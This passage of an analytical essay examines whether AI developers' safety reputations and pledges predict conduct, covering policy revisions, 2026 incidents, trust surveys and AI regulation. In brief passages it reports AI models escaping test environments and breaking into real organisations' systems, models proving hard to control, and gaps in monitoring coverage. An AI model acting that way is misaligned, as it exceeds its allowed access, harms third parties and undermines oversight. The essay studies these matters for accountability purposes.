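Anthropic (2026) made its change in February with version 3.0 of the policy. It said it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, and it now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

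Researchers disagree about whether this was a betrayal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and warned that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

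*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author had a say in the policy's original design, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. If critics treat every change as a broken promise, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep rules that do not work. I think this argument is right but incomplete.

A pledge to stop is mainly useful when stopping has become inconvenient. An outsider who trusted Anthropic because of its 2023 pledge was relying on a promise the company could rewrite.

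There is also a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors, because if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones take the lead. If every developer waits for the others, though, nobody stops. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute found that none had committed to pausing first and that their proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause.

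On this commitment, companies with a reputation for safety behaved no differently from the others. However, simply counting weakened promises would be misleading. DeepSeek and Mistral would rank ahead of Anthropic because they have never published a framework and so had no pledge to weaken.

### What outsiders learned in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had left their test environments three times and broken into the systems of real organisations. The Record reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helps it run tests, which had left the machines connected to the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed the break-ins until that week. Anthropic found them after OpenAI's recent disclosure of a similar incident prompted it to search its own records.

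Someone who knew only Anthropic's reputation would probably have expected it to notice the problem sooner. But Anthropic also looked for unfavorable evidence about itself and published what it found.

In October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

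Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some customers' business contact details and basic account records. It said the researchers never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

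The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic filed to go public the same month. The most useful opinion therefore comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Stamos thought the researchers had found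 a significant problem. He said every company struggles with the risks of outside software, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The intrusion is evidence about the security of Anthropic's business systems, but only weak evidence about how well the company guards its model weights. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which is mildly reassuring if true. The case also doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure than its rivals. Yildirim says other friendly hackers had recently exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. A fair comparison would need the same testers to spend the same time on each company.

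Also in October, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since widened that coverage.

In November, employees raised doubts about the safety of models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

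An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

"Many employees" is vague, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these sources know much more than the public does, and any who own shares could lose money if releases slow down. Their accounts support the argument that insiders will speak up, though they described a general fear about where the companies are heading rather than a specific skipped test or broken written commitment.

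### Evidence in favour of reputation

The same sources contain much evidence that developers with better reputations behave differently. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had documented tests for dangerous abilities, outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws. Meta's practices were somewhat weaker. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, and the remaining companies offered little or nothing to assess. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, had published a whistleblowing policy.

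Money can't explain all of this, because Meta came fourth despite being one of the richest companies in the world. Stanford HAI likewise attributes differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

Anthropic has also made some expensive choices. It restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and later released a version with more safeguards to the public. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. In Spence's terms, these choices are better signals than a mission statement, because a company that cared only about revenue would have found them harder to make.

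But the Pentagon dispute also shows that a company may know little about whether its own limits are followed. The Future of Life Institute describes an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about a military strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but he maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

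None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. The inconsistency was sharpest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company.

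A buyer who knew only the developers' reputations in 2026 could therefore have guessed fairly well which ones tested and disclosed more, but could not have reliably predicted whether a developer would keep its pledge to pause.

### Too few developers and too few disasters

None of this shows whether developers with good reputations cause less severe harm. To find a correlation, researchers need many developers and many outcomes, and AI has few of either.

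Suppose four of the nine developers are careful and five are careless, and one of the nine has a disaster. Even if care makes no difference, there is a 56% chance that the developer is a careless one. If two different developers have disasters, the chance that both are careless is 28%. Luck would become an unlikely explanation (4%) only after disasters at four different careless developers and none at a careful one, and nobody should want to wait for that many disasters.

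A clean record is no more informative. If the four careful developers each go three years without a disaster, they have 12 years of experience between them. At 95% confidence, that rules out only an annual risk above about 22% for each developer.

Researchers could study more common outcomes, such as minor security incidents, but they would still have only nine companies to compare. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for a study to have a good chance of detecting it. The relationship between a company's reputation and its conduct is probably weaker than that.

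The nine companies are not fully independent either, because they hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and respond to the same competitors. They also differ in how much damage their models could do. A weak model cannot break out of a test and into a company's network, however carelessly its developer runs the test. The developers with the best reputations for safety also have some of the most capable models, so they could have more serious incidents even if they take more care.

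A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them can also seem less safe than one that does neither, as happens with hospitals and data breaches. Anthropic's three break-ins are public only because it searched for them, and nobody knows what a similar search would find at a company that has never done one. The same openness would raise Anthropic's mark on a transparency scorecard. Both effects can occur without any change in how safe a company's models are.

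### Records that would settle it

Researchers could learn more from the release decisions developers make every few weeks than from rare disasters. For each release, a developer would record when testing started and finished, what the testers found, what they recommended, and whether it delayed the release or changed the model as a result. An independent body would hold these records and check a sample against internal messages and test logs.

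Suppose that, over several years, the four developers with good reputations had 20 releases with worrying test results and the other five had 25. If the first group delayed or fixed 16 of its releases and the second group 10, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the decisions were independent. Decisions within one company often aren't independent, so researchers would also need to check that one or two developers did not account for the whole difference.

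Incident records would need a common definition of an incident, and they should include near misses, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed. They should also state how much of the company's AI activity was monitored, because ten incidents found while monitoring all of it are less worrying than five found while monitoring a tenth.

Someone should keep a dated register of developers' commitments, with the exact wording of each one, every later change and the developer's reason for it. The most important entry would be how close the developer's best internal model was to a danger threshold when the developer rewrote the rule about that threshold. Outsiders cannot see this today. A developer that loosens a rule while its models are far below the threshold may simply have learned something, but if it does so in the month when a model is about to cross the threshold,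 its earlier promise gave very little assurance.

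## What the public and regulators accept as evidence about AI developers

Few people will ever consult a register of developers' commitments. Most know AI companies through their products and the news, and surveys suggest that public trust is low. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults had confidence in those leaders in November 2026, a lower share than had confidence in the other groups in the survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

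People's complaints about AI companies mostly concern harms they can see or read about. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults. The most common complaints were that people have used AI products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). A third said that AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk. Only 12% called the companies' leaders credible and trustworthy, and 13% said the companies were upfront about their products' limitations and risks. None of the 16 criticisms respondents could choose from concerned how a company tests its models or guards them against theft.

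### Which companies people trust

Morning Consult also asks whether people trust particular AI brands. The table compares its figures for March and April 2026 with the scores experts gave the same developers in the summer edition of the AI Safety Index. The third column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Developer (brand) | US adults with an opinion | Share of those who trust it | AI Safety Index score (A = 4) |
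|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 53% | 72% | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | 27% | 65% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 56% | 58% | 2.28 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 68% | 56% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | 32% | 50% | 0.47 |
| xAI | 20% | About 45% | 0.65 |

The public's ranking of the six developers is similar to the experts' ranking. A random ranking would match the experts' this closely about one time in 20. This is weak support for the idea that reputation is informative, but people may trust Gemini more because of Google's search engine than because of its safety tests, and they may distrust DeepSeek partly because it is Chinese. Also, 73% of Americans have no opinion about the developer with the highest safety score.

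The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The gap is small, and some respondents may have said they did not trust Amodei because they had never heard of him.

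Trust in the same product also varies widely between countries. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, at +80 in Nigeria, +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. Differences in how people use ChatGPT might explain some of this, but a 77-point gap is hard to attribute to the product's quality.

### Do labels change trust?

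Experiments can separate the effect of a certification label from everything else people know about a company, which surveys can't, but their results are mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect. But the first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

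Participants in that study most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, even though they understood these seals least. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a seal changes behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing part of a €100,000 inheritance through an online bank. Each person was offered either a human adviser or an investment program. The program came with no assurance, certification by TÜV (a well-known German inspection body), or a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences.

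A proof of this kind covers every possible input, which makes it stronger evidence than any test can provide. Yet people offered the proven program trusted it no more (3.04 out of 5) than people told nothing about quality (3.16). They invested an average of about €56,000, compared with about €52,000 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' trust did change when they learned how the investment had turned out after five years, even though the researchers told them that the market was partly responsible.

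People may also draw the wrong conclusion when a label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better labels increased trust and the price people thought a product was worth. People rated products with no label about the same as those with a middling one. In Stahl and Strausz's model, buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has something to hide. If real buyers assume instead that such a seller is average, a careless developer does better with no label than with a bad one. However, de Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system reduced trust in unlabelled ones, so people may become more suspicious of unlabelled systems once they know that a label exists.

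A label can change how much people trust an AI system even when it gives no information about quality. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 US adults debate a chatbot that the researchers described as either American or Chinese. All participants talked to the same OpenAI model. Before the debate, they rated the "Chinese" chatbot's goodwill and integrity about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, but rated its competence the same. The label did not affect how much the chatbot changed their minds.

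*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that users trusted an AI system slightly less when told it tended to flatter them, but the warning did little to reduce the influence of its advice. How much people say they trust a system is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it.

The closest experiment on company names used AI models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude preferred its own answers 47% of the time when the answers were unnamed and 60% when they were correctly named. People may or may not have similar biases.

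Trust follows quality when users can observe it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises *Certified But Imperfect*, an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. A certificate raised their initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53. After they had used the system, its reliability affected their trust most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. When a system performed badly, people felt more let down if it was certified. These users could see when the system was wrong, but customers never see safety tests, so a misleading certificate about those tests could keep its influence for much longer.

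### What people want instead

Most people support verification when pollsters ask about policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results. In a 2025 poll cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests.

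These answers didn't require respondents to give anything up, and a poll that mentioned slower releases or higher prices might find less support. People are also unsure who should be in charge. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. People can distrust both and still support independent review without contradiction, but their distrust of the government means that a government-backed auditor would not start with the public's confidence.

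### What the law accepts

The main AI laws rely more on companies' own evidence than the public says it would like.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can carry out the tests themselves, but the European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require the developer to give those experts access. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power.

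The *code of practice* published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter goes further than the Act by requiring signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. Exceptions apply, for example, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

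California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

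New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Governments can also ask for evidence as customers. Suppliers of cloud services to US federal agencies generally go through FedRAMP, a programme in which an accredited outside assessor examines their security controls. Under guidance from December 2025, agencies are to obtain documents from language model suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model.

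| Rule | Signature | Published policy | Company's own tests | Outside audit or testing | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not enough | Not enough | Accepted | Not routine, but the Commission can order an evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Commits the company to the code's measures | Framework goes to the Commission, with a public summary if needed | Required | Required for the most capable models, with exceptions | The same, under the AI Act |
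| California's SB 53 | Not enough | Required | Accepted | Optional, but the company must disclose it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not enough | Required | Accepted | Optional | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US federal procurement | Contract terms bind the supplier | Supplier's documents required | Accepted for model safety | Generally required for cloud security, not for model safety | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

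None of these rules treats a signature or a company's reputation as sufficient evidence. Most of them do accept a company's account of its own practices, and use penalties to deter false statements.

Whether a penalty deters a false safety claim depends on its size, the chance of having to pay it, and how much the developer saves by lying. If a developer saved $50 million by falsely saying that it ran a round of tests, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not deter it even if it were sure to be caught, unless the state could prove more than 50 violations or the scandal drove away customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, so its largest possible EU fine would be about $2 billion. A 2.5% chance of paying that fine would outweigh the $50 million saved. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be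 25%.

US procurement law tries to make fraud easier to discover by rewarding employees who expose it. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who exposes a false claim for federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. An engineer who knows that a supplier invented its test results therefore has a strong financial reason to report it.

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, which turns some voluntary promises into duties. If the developer makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law also gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vague, because vague promises could be safer for the company. A company that promises to finish a named test before every release can break the law by skipping that test, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only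 "appropriate testing".

### Proposals from late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a stricter law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Regulators would no longer have to accept a company's own tests as the main evidence. The plan's value would depend partly on who chooses the evaluators and whether a company can remove them.

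The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security requires much less. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could refuse all outside testing by saying it was never appropriate, so signing is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. Not signing is also weak evidence of carelessness, since outsiders test Google's models even though Google did not sign.

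Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make an audit a condition of selling to them, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. This rule could come into force faster than a general law, and a developer that objected could decline the contract. But it would not cover a developer that sells nothing to governments, or a model that a company keeps for its own use.

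### Would audits protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it was meant to control. In Verasight's survey of Americans, 43% said regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public.

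Audits can give large companies an advantage over small ones because much of the cost is fixed. A $1 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million a year, and less than 0.002% of Anthropic's. If the start-up gives up as a result, Anthropic has one fewer competitor. Large companies can also afford to send experts to every meeting where officials write the standards, and those experts may steer the standards towards tests their companies' models already pass.

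Requiring audits only above a revenue threshold solves most of the cost problem. For companies above SB 53's threshold of $500 million, the same audit would cost at most 0.2% of revenue. However, a small company can build a dangerous model, especially if it starts from one that someone else has released. A rule could therefore exempt small companies unless their models have dangerous abilities, and charge developers for audits in proportion to their revenue. The start-up with $5 million in revenue might then pay $5,000 towards its own audit, and larger companies would cover the rest.

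Some of Amodei's proposals would also burden the leading developers most. A requirement to set aside a much stronger internal model for 90 days, for example, wouldn't affect start-ups, because they don't have one. The power to block training is more worrying, because an official could use it against a challenger at the request of an established company. Concern about regulatory capture is a good reason to keep developers from writing the tests or choosing the auditors, but not to let them keep evaluating their own work, which also benefits them.

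### Choosing whom to inspect first

Even a strong law would leave regulators short of people. Suppose a regulator oversees twelve developers and has enough inspectors for four thorough inspections a year. It can compare the value of each inspection with

chance that the developer is careless × harm that its carelessness could cause × chance that an inspection would fix the problem

Signals such as policies and certificates affect only the first term. The second depends mostly on what the developer's models can do and how many people they could affect. The third may be similar for every developer.

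The table applies this to three invented developers, leaving out the third term. The chances come from the example in which half of all developers are careless. In that example, 90% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones publish a safety policy, and 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones pass an independent test. Harm is in arbitrary points.

| Developer | What the regulator knows | Chance that it is careless | Possible harm | Expected harm |
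|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Strongest model; has published a policy | 44% | 100 | 44 |
| Birch | Weaker model; has no policy | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| Cedar | Weaker model; has passed an independent test | 10% | 40 | 4 |

The inspectors should visit Alder first, even though Birch looks more careless, because a mistake at Alder would do more damage. Several real developers with good reputations for safety belong near the top of the inspection list for the same reason. The signals are useful further down that list, where they are a reason to visit Birch well before Cedar.

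The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 warn that developers who haven't signed the EU's code of practice may face more requests for information and access, because the Commission will know less about how they comply. Signing can therefore reduce the Commission's scrutiny, but it doesn't show that a developer complies.

There is good evidence from Gujarat that inspections work better when the regulator chooses which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The inspections the regulator targeted itself found more of the extreme polluters, because officials had some idea where to look. The researchers estimated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as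 the same number of random ones would have.

### How developers would game the signals

Plants in Gujarat could not avoid inspectors by publishing a policy, but if AI developers could, every careless developer would publish one. In the example, 45 of the 50 careful developers and all 50 careless ones would then have a policy, so a developer with a policy would have a 53% chance of being careless, slightly above the 50% average for all developers. Because the regulator rewarded it, a policy would no longer be evidence of care, much as the TRUSTe seal attracted websites that needed a good name.

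Careless developers would find it harder to fake an independent test, but they could look for a lenient tester. If 60% of careless developers passed instead of 10%, a developer that passed would have a 40% chance of being careless, and Cedar's expected harm would rise from 4 points to 16.

Developers might also hide bad news. If each reported incident made an inspection more likely, a company could reduce its chance of being inspected by monitoring its models less closely. A regulator should therefore hesitate to inspect a developer for volunteering a report, but should send inspectors promptly when it learns that a developer concealed an incident. Companies have less control over employee complaints, though a rival could encourage false ones.

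The best protection is to keep every developer's chance of inspection above zero, whatever signals it presents. The regulator could choose three of its four inspections by expected harm and draw the fourth by lottery from the other nine developers. Each of the nine would have an 11% chance of inspection each year, and about a 45% chance over five years.

The lottery would deter cheating only if the penalty were large. If an inspection exposes a false claim four times out of five, a cheating developer outside the top three has about a 9% chance of being caught in a given year. If cheating saves it $50 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $560 million to outweigh the saving. The EU could impose a penalty that large only on a company with a turnover above roughly $19 billion. For smaller developers, the power to restrict a model or delay its release would probably matter more than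 a fine.

The lottery would also let the regulator check whether signals such as policies still predicted which developers would pass inspection. If developers with policies failed random inspections as often as those without, the regulator could stop giving policies any weight. With one random inspection a year, this might take a decade to learn, and the developers and their models would have changed by then. Regulators in Brussels, California and New York could learn faster by running the same kind of lottery and sharing the results.
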